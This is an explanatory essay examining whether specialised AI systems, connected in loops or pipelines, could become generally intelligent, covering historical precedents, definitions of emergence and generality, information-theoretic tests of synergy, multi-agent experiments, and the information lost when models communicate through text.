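# Could specialised AI systems, connected and left to interact, become generally intelligent?

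## The proposal and the argument behind it

A composed system is a group of separately built AI systems joined so that the output of one becomes the input of another. For about half a century people have suggested that a mind could arise from this kind of arrangement, and since about 2020 they have applied the idea to language models, image generators and similar programs. Some hope and others fear that the result will be artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI system able to do most kinds of intellectual work that people do. In the boldest version of the proposal, general intelligence would emerge with very little engineering if enough capable systems were connected, given something to start on and left to run, even though nobody designed it and no single part has it.

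### How it would work

In this field, a model is a large mathematical function whose internal numbers, called parameters, come from training on examples. A language model has learned to predict how a text continues, so it can answer a question or write a story by continuing the text it receives, called the prompt. Other models turn a description into a picture, put a picture into words, or turn a script into speech. Each of these is a specialist, a system built or set up for one kind of work. Language models don't fit this definition well, since a single one can translate, write code and discuss history, and much of the dispute is about how far they can be called specialists.

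To compose the systems, a designer picks a shared framework, the medium and rules through which they exchange information. Plain text is the obvious choice. Someone then writes the seed prompt, the instruction that starts the interaction, and no human adds anything after that. Suppose the prompt asks for a harbour in a town whose sea freezes every winter. The language model writes a plan, the image generator draws it, and the image describer turns the drawing into words, which become the language model's next prompt. If the drawing has a quay that traps the ice, the description may mention it and the second plan may move it. The arrangement has no stopping point, so the exchange continues, perhaps into the town's history and songs. When the systems receive only each other's outputs, with no outside data, goal or feedback, they form a closed loop.

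Real exchanges between AI systems often don't meet that condition. The forum post *An experiment in human-AI co-evolution* describes a structured convention on AI alignment held by five AI systems, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. A person prompted the systems and relayed the results from round to round, and so helped shape what they produced.

Two facts limit what a closed loop can accumulate. First, the models' parameters normally don't change while they run, so a week of conversation leaves each model unchanged. Anything the composed system learns has to be kept in the messages or in an external store. Second, every language model has a context window, which limits how much text it can take in at one time. Once the messages outgrow that window, the system has to drop or summarise the older ones.

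Most composed systems in practical use have more structure than the bare loop. They give the language model tools, which are programs such as a calculator or a search engine that the model can call by writing a request in a fixed form. An agent is a language model set up to choose and carry out actions over many steps, usually with tools and memory. An orchestrator is the component that splits a task, assigns the pieces and combines the results. *How AGI could end up being many different specialized AI's*, a forum post from about 2023, describes such a pipeline for video essays, in which ChatGPT writes the script, a synthetic voice reads it, the image generator Midjourney illustrates it, and perhaps another model extracts the image prompts from the script. The post predicted that a single network trained directly on finished videos would produce garbled nonsense. That prediction looks outdated,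 because single models now generate video with matching sound.

### Where the idea comes from

The proposal's oldest working ancestor is Hearsay-II, which Carnegie Mellon University built in the 1970s to understand spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) reported correct interpretations for 90 percent of test sentences, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. The system consisted of about a dozen independent programs, called knowledge sources, which communicated by reading and writing a shared database called the blackboard. Each knowledge source had a condition and an action to take when an entry met that condition. For example, when one wrote a likely syllable on the blackboard, another proposed some 50 candidate words for the same stretch of sound. Others strung words into phrases,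 predicted the neighbours of a phrase, or rated every entry for credibility. Since each entry could trigger several more, the number of possible actions grew rapidly, so the designers added a scheduler that ranked the waiting actions by how useful they were likely to be for recognising the sentence. Another program only decided when to stop. The bare loop lacks both a goal and a way to decide when to stop.

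Marvin Minsky, who worked at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Lab, applied the idea to the whole mind. Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, traces Minsky's theory to a robot of the late 1960s that copied children's block structures using a camera and a mechanical hand. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert found that no single method worked well. Vision alone rarely gave the shape of a block, so the robot also needed to know which objects were likely to be there. In the *Prologue* to *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky wrote that mindless agents, joined "in certain very special ways", yield true intelligence. His agents are about the size of a subroutine, far smaller than the agents of present-day AI. The qualifier matters because Minsky's society includes managers that regulate the other agents, censors that suppress unproductive lines of thought, and a "B-brain" that monitors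 the rest of the mind for looping and meandering. He also did not expect the agents to share a language. He argued that the fewer things an agent does, the less likely they are to correspond to anything another agent does, which makes translation harder. Singh noted that by 2003 few people had tried to implement much of the theory, so it offers more ideas than evidence.

The psychologist Bernard Baars based a theory of consciousness on the blackboard. His *Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988) describes the nervous system as a collection of unconscious specialised processors that have no central executive and exchange information through a "global workspace". He compared it to an auditorium full of experts who each speak a technical jargon and share one large blackboard. They compete for room on it, and whatever is written there reaches all of them, including experts whose relevance nobody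 could have known in advance. Because the workspace is slow and can show only one consistent message at a time, Baars reserved it for novel or ambiguous problems that no single expert can solve. Once somebody finds a reliable method, a single expert should take the problem over. *How conscious experience and working memory interact* (Baars and Franklin, 2003) describes a working version called IDA, a program that did the job of a personnel officer, assigning sailors to new tours of duty and negotiating with them in natural language. Many small pieces of code competed to broadcast their contents in a repeating nine-step cycle that included setting goals, but the combined system was still specialised for one job.

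In 2019 Eric Drexler proposed an economic version of the idea, called comprehensive AI services, in which a growing number of narrow systems, each doing a bounded task, could together supply what people want from a general one. This doesn't require intelligence to emerge from interaction between the services, because people order the work. The forum post on specialised AIs makes a similar case from efficiency. The ChatGPT of its day often made illegal chess moves, yet anyone could make it play better than the best humans by passing the moves to Stockfish, a chess engine, and relaying the replies. Even a far stronger general system might still use a chess engine, just as people who could train themselves in mental arithmetic use calculators. The post concedes that a rigid division of labour may miss methods a generalist would have found, and that skill in one field sometimes transfers to another.

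Leo Gao's contribution dates from the months after OpenAI released GPT-3, an early large language model. Gao (2020), in *Building AGI Using Language Models*, starts from the way such models learn. Training lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word. The loss has a floor, the Shannon entropy of language:

H(X) = −Σ f(x) log f(x)

Here f(x) is the probability of a piece of text x, the sum runs over all possible texts, and H(X) measures the randomness that no predictor can remove. A model first lowers its loss by getting spelling and grammar right. After that, it can improve only by capturing subtler things such as logical consistency, how people behave and how the world works. A model whose loss is close enough to H(X) must therefore contain a usable model of the world, which people can consult by asking in ordinary language what would happen next.

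A predictor doesn't act on its own, so Gao added a goal, such as obtaining as many paperclips as possible. The program prompts the language model for a list of actions available in the current situation, then queries it for how many paperclips a given sequence of actions would bring. It repeats this over many imagined sequences, using Monte Carlo tree search, and takes the action with the best expected result. The language model breaks that action into smaller steps and turns them into code or keystrokes. The agent's memory is a text that the model summarises and prunes, and a separate module converts images and web pages into text. Gao called the plan a thought experiment and said its weakest point was that nobody knew how close to the floor a model had to come. Today's agents have kept much of the design, including the text memory and the output as code, though they usually write their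 next action directly and skip the tree search. However, the plan relies on one broad predictor with supporting modules and involves no conversation among equals. The image model only converts images into text, which Gao thought much better than images at encoding complex ideas without ambiguity.

Forum discussions of ChatGPT added an argument from the brain. On this view, arithmetic, language, vision and movement depend on different brain systems, which often developed independently and at different times but happen to work together well, and a person is aware mainly of their results. If a general mind can be made of such parts, ChatGPT's weakness in mathematics or spatial reasoning hardly matters, provided it can recognise the gap and call a system that fills it. The analogy shows that a general mind can have specialised parts, but it is weaker on how the parts came to fit together. Brain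 systems that arose at different times still evolved inside one line of animals, whose survival depended on how well those systems worked together, and they keep adjusting to one another throughout life. Minsky also allowed for this in a passage that Singh quotes, where he attributes the coherence of a personality to interactions "under elaborate genetic control". Frozen models from different companies have not evolved together and do not adjust to one another.

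### The argument in five premises

No ancestor states the whole argument for the bold version. Put together, it needs five premises.

1. The specialists' skills together cover most of what general intelligence needs.
2. A shared medium can carry what one system needs from another.
3. Left to interact from a seed prompt, the systems keep producing useful new work.
4. The whole then does things that no part can do, and that no single system with the same resources can do either.
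5. This surplus is broad enough to count as general.

Premise 1 concerns coverage, which is easy to overestimate. A language model, an image generator and a speech generator cover several kinds of output, but a general intelligence may also need to learn from experience, and adding more frozen models does not provide that ability. Premise 2 faces Minsky's doubt about translation between small languages. Another difficulty is that Gao's design reduces every image to a summary, so the rest of the system cannot use whatever the summary leaves out.

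Premise 4 is easy to support if connected systems only have to beat their separate parts. ChatGPT connected to Wolfram Alpha, a program that computes answers to mathematical questions, could answer more questions than either could alone. It is harder to show that the pair also beats one system with the same resources. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY, an early rival to the university's own blackboard system, Hearsay-II, used the same grammar and vocabulary. A compiler merged most of HARPY's knowledge beforehand into one network of 15,000 nodes, and a fairly simple search then matched the speech against that network. Erman and colleagues pointed out that the network took 13 hours to compile, that it would grow very large for a more complex language, and that new kinds of knowledge were awkward to add. Even so, HARPY showed that knowledge Hearsay-II had spread over many programs could also work in a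 single network. A fair test of premise 4 would therefore give the composed system and a single system the same tools and the same amount of computation.

A pipeline that makes video essays can do something that none of its parts can, but that is only one ability, and having a broad range of abilities is a further step.

Premise 3, the claim that the systems will keep producing useful work unaided, is the easiest for a designer to drop, and none of the earlier systems and proposals relies on it. Hearsay-II had a scheduler and a stopping program, Minsky's society has managers, IDA has goals, Gao's agent has its paperclips, and Drexler's services answer to customers. A composed system no longer has to stay productive unaided once it has a goal, outside feedback or a person checking its work. These additions also make premises 1 and 2 easier to satisfy, but don't remove them. An orchestrator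 can ask for a garbled message again, and a human supervisor can supply a missing skill, although the human then counts as part of the system. Feedback could also retrain the models, but then they are no longer frozen, and the system has gained a capacity to learn that the original proposal did not give it.

A company that only wants a better product can ignore premises 4 and 5, since ChatGPT with Stockfish plays strong chess whether or not anything has emerged. Anyone who claims that general intelligence arises from connecting the systems has to defend both. Steering makes premise 4 harder to establish, because each goal, check and correction a designer adds is another possible source of the result.

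## What "emergent" and "general" have to mean

Premises 4 and 5 are that connected systems do more than their parts and that this extra ability is general. Testing either premise requires deciding what would count as "emergent" or "general". "Emergent" is harder to define. People use it in at least four senses, and they often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

### Four senses of "emergent"

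In the loosest sense, an ability is emergent if the system's builders didn't expect it. GPT-3 did no better than chance at Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that Google's PaLM later beat chance on the same test by being much larger, without the suggested change of architecture. This kind of surprise depends on what the builders knew, and it fades once somebody explains the result.

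The philosopher Mark Bedau proposed a stricter test in 1997. A property is weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their rules but can be derived only by running the system or simulating it step by step. One of his examples was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. The rules fit in two sentences, yet there is no general shortcut for predicting what a starting pattern will become. A long exchange between language models probably qualifies too. But an exchange that decayed into one endlessly repeated phrase would also qualify, so weak emergence is poor evidence of intelligence.

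The philosopher David Chalmers's 2006 definition of strong emergence requires truths about the whole that nobody could deduce, even in principle, from complete knowledge of the parts. Chalmers thought consciousness was the one clear case. The behaviour of a composed system can't be strongly emergent, because the system is a computation. Anyone who had the models' parameters, the message rules and the random numbers used for each output could reproduce the whole exchange. This doesn't settle whether such a system could be conscious, but none of the five premises depends on that.

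Since 2022, AI researchers have often used "emergent" in a sense of their own, for abilities that appear abruptly as models get larger.

### Abrupt abilities and how to score them

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it, smaller ones lack it, and extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. They measured scale mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. On three-digit addition and similar sums, GPT-3 models' scores stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations, in the model with 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Some techniques followed the same pattern, such as having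 a model write out its intermediate steps, which helped with mathematical word problems only from about 10²³ operations upwards. Better training data can lower these thresholds.

A year later Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring can create the jump. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows:

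L(N) = (N/c)^α, with c > 0 and α < 0

The chance of getting one token right is then p = exp(−L(N)), which rises just as smoothly. If an answer has k tokens and counts as correct only when all of them are right, accuracy is about p^k. This treats mistakes in different tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues concede isn't true, though the curves still match the published ones. For a five-digit answer with one token per digit, as p goes from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the average number of wrong digits falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5, while the share of fully correct answers rises from 3 percent to 17 percent to 59 percent.

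They tested the idea on four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they scored the same outputs by the number of edits needed to correct each answer, the jump disappeared. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but added more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance, by a margin too small to show up in a short test. They also reviewed the abilities that others had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 percent of these abilities appeared under two metrics. One gives a mark only for an exact match, and the other only if the model rates the correct option most likely. Finally, they chose metrics that made abilities look emergent in image networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of emergence.

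Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They warned that exact matching can disguise gradual progress, and they found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved even while the scores stayed near chance. But they considered scoring an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be exactly right. Multiple-choice marks are also all-or-nothing, so testing this objection required finer scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used two such scores on MMLU and a similar exam called C-Eval. One was the probability that a model gave to the correct option, and the other was the Brier score, the squared error of all the predicted probabilities. Both still began to improve only once the training loss had dropped below a certain threshold.

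The dispute now is largely about how well anyone can predict the jumps. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a study of 25 collections of training text in which continuous scores from very small models, using 0.01 percent of the target compute, made results on five common benchmarks more than 80 percent predictable. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that abilities arrive abruptly and at random, whereas earlier studies had found that training loss falls smoothly as models and their training data grow. In its experiments, intervening on a few attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model draws on, could bring out an ability before it appeared naturally. Loss can fall smoothly while abilities arrive abruptly if the overall loss is the sum of many small jumps in different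 skills.

At least one jump has a known mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models learn to complete a repeated pattern, so that after "A B C A B" they predict C. The models studied learned this between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, a narrow window in which they formed attention heads that look back to the earlier occurrence. When the architecture was changed so that those heads formed more easily, the jump came earlier, which is hard to explain as an effect of scoring. Researchers have also predicted, with some success, whether an ability would emerge in models with up to four times the compute, using the results of fine-tuning small models on the task. But nearly all the evidence that internal changes give early warning comes from looking back over finished training runs, as Barez and colleagues note.

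So the choice of metric explains many of the original cases, but not all. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, leaves open whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps under a coarse metric but climbs steadily under a fine one. The answer probably depends on how the ability is used. A bank can't use a sum with one wrong digit, so for the bank the jump is real even if the share of correct digits rises steadily.

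Even a complete answer would not settle premise 4, because these studies compare large models with small ones, not groups with their members. The two questions are easy to confuse. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts", although the experiments had not compared any whole with its parts. The lesson about scoring still applies to groups. Suppose a pipeline has five stages and each gets its piece right 70 percent of the time. If every stage has to succeed, 17 percent of jobs come out right. If each stage improves to 90 percent, 59 percent do. Someone who counted only the jobs that came out right could mistake a moderate improvement in every stage for something new in the pipeline as a whole.

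### Information that only the whole provides

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, offer a definition that does compare a whole with its parts. Under their definition, a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about the outcome of interest, meaning information that several parts provide together and none provides alone. The mathematics measures information in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the number of bits of uncertainty about Y that knowing X removes. For two parts, X₁ and X₂, and an outcome Y, the total splits into four pieces:

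I(X₁,X₂;Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

Redundant information (Red) is available from either part. Unique information (Un₁ or Un₂) is available from one part and not the other. Synergistic information (Syn) requires both. What X₁ provides alone is Red + Un₁, and what X₂ provides alone is Red + Un₂. That makes three equations with four unknowns, so somebody has to add a rule. A common choice is the minimum rule, which sets redundancy equal to whatever the less informative part provides:

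Red = min{ I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y) }

Three small cases with fair bits show how it works. All figures are in bits, and unique information is zero throughout.

| Case | X₁ alone | X₂ alone | Both together | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| XOR (Y is 1 if the bits differ) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AND (Y is 1 if both bits are 1) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

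In the copy case, two systems report the same coin toss, so the second report adds nothing. In the XOR case, by contrast, neither report is informative without the other. Encryption with a random one-time key works this way, since a reader can learn nothing about the original message from the encrypted message or the key alone, but can recover all of it from both.

A shipment that leaves only if two inspectors both approve it is an example of AND. If each inspector independently approves half of all shipments, a shipment leaves one time in four, so there are 0.81 bits of uncertainty about whether it leaves. When the first inspector refuses, no uncertainty remains, and when the first approves, the shipment is equally likely to leave or stay, so one bit remains. The average is half a bit, so the first inspector's decision provides 0.81 − 0.50 = 0.31 bits, and by symmetry so does the second's.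 The minimum rule treats those 0.31 bits as redundant and the other 0.50 of the 0.81 bits as synergistic.

That result depends heavily on the rule. The inspectors decide independently, so it is odd to say that their information overlaps, and Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the minimum rule can find redundancy between unrelated parts. They also apply a different measure to AND, which counts only what one could disclose about the outcome without revealing anything about either input on its own, and get 0.31 bits of synergy. Since Syn = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y) + Red, a rule that gives more redundancy also gives more synergy. The minimum rule gives the highest possible redundancy, so 0.50 is an upper limit on synergy. Researchers have proposed many alternatives, but some of the properties they want are incompatible, so no single measure suits every purpose.

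Synergy is also a far weaker property than intelligence. An XOR gate, one of the simplest circuits, has as much synergy as two bits allow. Synergy is not unique to connected systems either. Riedl and Rosas cite work that found it between attention heads in the middle layers of single language models, where disabling the synergistic heads hurt performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant ones. An investigator can therefore treat a model as a whole made of attention heads or as one part of a larger system.

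For large groups the full calculation is out of reach, because the number of pieces explodes and becomes unmanageable at about six parts. Riedl and Rosas therefore describe a practical test. Choose a signal V that describes the state of the group, such as its total error, and let X₁ to Xₙ be the states of the parts. Then compare how well the signal predicts its own value ℓ steps later with the sum of what the parts predict about it:

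Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V later)

A positive score indicates that the group's state predicts its future better than the parts' separate predictions added together. However, the sum counts shared information once for every part that has it. Suppose ten agents all hold the same bit, which never changes, and V is that bit. The group's state predicts 1 bit and the agents' predictions add up to 10, so the score is −9. Now suppose V also includes a second lasting bit that depends on all the agents jointly, as in XOR, and that no single agent reveals. This adds a full bit of synergy, but the score only rises to −8. A negative score is therefore inconclusive. A positive score also needs careful interpretation, because when the parts predict almost nothing, it mainly reflects how well the group's state predicts its own future.

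### Ten agents guess a number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied these ideas to a guessing game. Ten agents each propose a whole number from 0 to 50, and their numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses and don't know how many others there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

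Agents do worse in this game when they behave alike. Suppose the target is 173. If all ten guess 17, the total is 170 and the feedback is "too low". If all move up to 18, the total is 180 and the feedback is "too high". Identical agents would alternate between these guesses forever, although seven 17s and three 18s would reach the target. The agents need to act differently from one another, but nobody can assign them their roles.

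Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents received the rules and advice to keep halving the range of possible numbers. In the persona condition, each agent also had an invented character with a name, a job and a personality. The third condition kept the personas and added an instruction to consider what the others might guess and adjust to complement them. Riedl calls this the theory-of-mind condition, after the psychology term for reasoning about other minds.

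When the groups were pooled, the practical test, with the group's total error as its signal, gave a typical score above zero in all three conditions after corrections for chance and for trends over time. Tested individually, only about 3.5 percent of groups passed the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, which is no more than chance would produce. A second test measured what pairs of agents jointly predicted about their own next guesses, and 32 percent of groups passed it: 37 percent in the plain condition, 44 percent with personas and 18 percent with the theory-of-mind instruction. When Riedl repeated this second test with the minimum rule and another correction for small samples, 20 percent passed. Riedl calls that rule the more conservative choice, although in the equation for Syn, a higher estimate of redundancy raises the estimate of synergy.

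The theory-of-mind groups were the only ones in which the guesses of three agents, taken together, reliably predicted the group's next error. But the three agents' guesses predicted it no better than those of the best two, so the coordination consisted mostly of pairs lining up with a shared signal. Agents in these groups also differed most consistently from one another, with some regularly guessing higher and others lower.

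Yet the groups were about equally successful in all three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but the combination did (interaction β = 0.24, p = 0.014). This may be because agents that all follow the feedback in step are well aligned but overshoot together, while agents with different habits may form a pattern that predicts the next miss without making it smaller. To hit 173, some agents have to stay put while others move in the right direction.

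The link between synergy and success is tentative. Groups stopped playing once they found the number, so the groups that did worst had the longest records, and Riedl had to measure synergy over the first ten rounds only. The estimated effect of the theory-of-mind instruction on success, through synergy, just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). Results from four other models were mixed. Groups of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents solved 60 to 75 percent of games, depending on the condition, while groups of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B solved 5.5 to 14 percent. Agents based on Qwen3, a reasoning model, tended to keep reconsidering what the others might be doing, until Riedl instructed them to repeat their last guess if they noticed they were re-evaluating it.

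Riedl's experiment shows that agents can become different in useful ways without a designer assigning their roles. This matters for premise 4 but does not establish it. Riedl did not set out to show that a team beats a single agent, and that would be hard to show with this task. A single player who chose the total directly could find any number from 0 to 500 within nine guesses by halving the range. The game is difficult because ten players each contribute to the total without seeing one another.

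### What counts as general

Two proposed definitions of AGI are useful for premise 5 because both treat generality as breadth. *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) rates performance and generality separately. Performance runs from "emerging", about equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, through "competent", at least as good as the median skilled adult, up to "superhuman". A system is general if it reaches a given level across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Stockfish is therefore superhuman but narrow, while the ChatGPT of 2023 was general but only emerging. A system's rating depends only on what it can do, so a composed system could qualify as readily as a single network. The paper doesn't specify exactly which tasks to include or how many a system must master.

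*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It lists ten abilities, drawn from a psychological theory of human abilities and each worth 10 percent of the total score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 a little under 60 percent, and both scored at or near zero on storing long-term memories.

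An average of this kind can make a collection of specialists look more general than it is. A system with full marks on nine abilities and none for storing memories would score 90 percent but couldn't retain anything it learned, a condition Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia. They are also more suspicious of add-ons than Morris and colleagues are. A long context window or a search through stored documents can make up for missing memory on many tests, but they regard these as workarounds that hide a gap. A defender of composed systems could reply that people use notebooks too. The disagreement matters because frozen models can remember only through the messages or an external store. One test would be to teach the whole system, including any external store, an unfamiliar skill and see whether it still has the skill a month later.

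### Three baselines

Breadth supports premise 5 only if composition added the abilities in question, and to find out, a tester needs something to compare the system with. The easiest baseline to beat is the best part, the single component with the highest average score over all the tasks. A perfect router is harder. It hands each task to whichever part does best on that task and never combines their work. If sᵢ(t) is the score of part i on task t, the two baselines are:

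Best part = maxᵢ averageₜ sᵢ(t)

Perfect router = averageₜ maxᵢ sᵢ(t)

The router never scores lower than the best part and can score much higher. If one specialist solves half the tasks and another solves the other half, the best part scores 50 percent and the router 100 percent. A composed system that scores 90 percent would then beat each part by 40 points without solving any task that neither could solve alone. Because a perfect router chooses with hindsight, it can also benefit from luck. If ten systems guess at random among four options, at least one will be right on about 94 percent of questions, so a careful tester runs each part several times.

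The remaining baseline is a single system with the same tools and the same amount of computation as the composed system, including the computation used for messages. No formula relates its score to those of the other two baselines, so finding out whether it is higher or lower requires an experiment.

A language model with a calculator shows how the baselines differ. On a test that mixes history questions with bare sums, the pair beats the language model alone but only equals the router, which would send the sums to the calculator and the rest to the model. On word problems with long numbers, the pair can beat the router too, because the model can read the problems but may get the multiplication wrong, and the calculator can't read them. The equal-budget comparison gives the single system the same calculator, which makes it identical to the pair, so the gain comes from using a tool rather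 than from interaction between AI systems.

A majority vote can be more accurate than any model in the group, but this is a weaker result than it seems. If three models each answer 70 percent of questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 78 percent of the time. The router scores 97 percent, because it is right whenever at least one model is. Voting can never beat the router, because a vote can only select an answer that one of the models gave. On an equal budget, one model could answer three times and keep its most frequent answer. The mixed group does better only if different models share fewer mistakes than one model repeats.

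Voting also shows that a test for synergy needs the right target. If three voters each decide by tossing a fair coin, each vote provides 0.19 bits of information about the result of the ballot, or 0.57 bits in total. Together the three votes determine the result, which is 1 bit, so at least 0.43 bits must come from combinations of votes. The votes are synergistic with respect to the result, but they provide no information about the correct answer to the question.

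Some tasks need two specialists at once, such as finding the best move from a photograph of a chessboard. An image describer can report where the pieces are but can't play well, while Stockfish plays superbly but needs the position in symbols. Neither can solve the task alone, so the best part and the router both fail, but the two systems together succeed if the description places every piece correctly. This is the kind of surplus over the parts that premise 4 needs, though it still has to hold up in the equal-budget comparison with a single model that can read images and call Stockfish itself.

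Which comparison matters most depends on the question. A regulator worried about what a network of existing systems could do next month should compare it with the router, since an ability is just as dangerous if a single system could also have had it. Published tests often show groups of agents beating a single agent, but unless both used the same amount of computation, the groups may have won because they used more. To show that general intelligence arises from connecting systems, a network would have to beat a single system given equal computation, across most of the abilities on a list like the one Hendrycks and colleagues drew up. Reading chess positions from photographs would be a very small part of that.

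## How specialised systems are joined, and what is lost between them

Premise 1 concerns the specialists' combined skills, and premise 2 concerns the medium that connects them. Designers have tried connecting specialists through plain text, shared numerical vectors, trained connecting layers and standard message protocols. These media differ in how much information they carry and how much access to the models they require.

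### Text between unchanged models

Text is the simplest medium, because language models already accept it and no model needs retraining. *Socratic Models* (Zeng, Attarian and colleagues at Google, 2022) used text to join GPT-3 to OpenAI's CLIP. CLIP turns a picture and a piece of text into two lists of numbers, called vectors, and measures how closely they match. It can rank texts it is given but cannot write its own.

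To caption a photograph, the system first uses CLIP to compare it with ready-made lists. One list has four kinds of image (photo, cartoon, sketch and painting), another has six phrases for the number of people, and longer lists name places and objects. A script inserts the best matches into a prompt for GPT-3. The prompt includes three places where the photo was probably taken, some objects it may contain, and a request for a short creative caption. GPT-3 writes 20 candidates, sampled with enough randomness to differ. CLIP then compares each candidate with the photograph, and the system returns the best match. For one picture, the system returned a sentence about an outdoor market selling everything from plantains to Japanese bananas. ClipCap, a model trained for captioning, described the same picture as a bunch of bananas on a table. GPT-3 never received the photograph, so CLIP's final ranking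 was the only check on the details GPT-3 added.

Zeng and colleagues tested the system on 100 images using CIDEr, which measures how much a caption's phrases overlap with those in human-written captions, giving extra weight to distinctive phrases. The system scored 44.5, against 18.0 for ZeroCap, an earlier method that also needed no training for the task. ClipCap scored 152.4. Part of that gap comes from style, since GPT-3 wrote longer and more colourful captions than people had. When the prompt included three sample captions, which contained no information about the photograph, the score rose to 76.3. But the system also lost visual detail. Zeng and colleagues note that it often missed the colour of a shirt, the expression on a face or the relative positions of objects.

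Another of their experiments gives some idea of where the loss occurs. GPT-3 captioned images from articles, using the article's text and CLIP's guesses about the image. It scored 38.9, compared with 11.3 for the best earlier model, which had learned from more than 77,000 such images. When GPT-3 also received an accurate description of the image from the test collection, it scored 93.8. This suggests that the main weakness was CLIP's limited ability to describe images in words, and that text could have carried much more information. However, GPT-3 did about as well from the article alone, so the 38.9 is poor evidence that the two models were working well together.

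Text worked better when it added information the other system lacked. In a test of matching videos to captions, CLIP alone used only the pictures. The combined system also transcribed the speech, had GPT-3 summarise it and compared the summary with the captions. On the 1,007 videos with long transcripts, this raised the share of correct first choices from 41.5 to 54.9 percent. Here the specialists had complementary skills, as premise 1 requires.

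In *Socratic Models*, people wrote the script that determined which system ran when. HuggingGPT, which researchers at Zhejiang University and Microsoft introduced in 2023, left the planning to ChatGPT. ChatGPT turns a request into a list of tasks, uses written descriptions of the models on Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, to pick one for each task, and combines their results into an answer. In one demonstration, the user asked for a picture of a girl reading a book in the same pose as a boy in an existing photograph, followed by a spoken description. One model extracted the boy's pose, another drew the girl from it, and others described the new picture and read the description aloud. The pose was passed between models as an image file, so no system had to put it into words.

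Minsky doubted that very narrow agents could translate for one another. These systems avoid the problem by putting a broad language model in the middle, which can interpret almost anything that arrives as text. This makes premise 2 more plausible, but one of the parts is then already fairly general before anyone connects it to the others.

### How much a caption can carry

Suppose an image describer may use 50 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 100,000. A choice among 100,000 options carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits. An uncompressed colour image has three colour values per pixel, each of 8 bits:

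Caption: 50 × log₂(100,000) ≈ 830 bits

Image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels: 1,024 × 1,024 × 3 × 8 ≈ 25 million bits

Storing the image takes about 30,000 times as many bits as the caption can hold, so encoding it exactly in the caption's vocabulary would take about 1.5 million tokens.

Both figures are upper limits. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a good compressed copy might need only one or two million bits. Words are also partly predictable from the words before them, so a real caption carries far fewer than 830 bits. The lists in *Socratic Models* limited the information further. Choosing one of four kinds of image gives 2 bits, choosing one of six phrases about people gives 2.6, and choosing three places in order from a list of about 360 gives about 25. GPT-3 therefore received about 30 bits about the photograph, plus some object names. CLIP's final choice among 20 captions could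 add at most 4.3 more.

No later step can restore what the caption omits. If an answer A depends on the image X only through the caption C, then in the notation of mutual information

I(X;A) ≤ I(X;C) ≤ H(C) ≤ 830 bits

where H(C) is the uncertainty about which caption will arrive. The receiving model can fill gaps with general knowledge, for instance by assuming that a banana is yellow. This works for typical pictures and fails for unusual ones.

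Many tasks need far less than 830 bits. Saying whether a picture contains a dog takes one bit, and choosing among four answers takes two. Each square of a chessboard is either empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so the whole position takes at most 64 × log₂(13), or about 237 bits. But a description can omit facts a task needs even when it has room for them. A caption such as "two people playing chess in a park" leaves out the position because the describer couldn't know that it mattered. Text works well when the relevant facts are few and easy to name, and the describer knows which ones to report.

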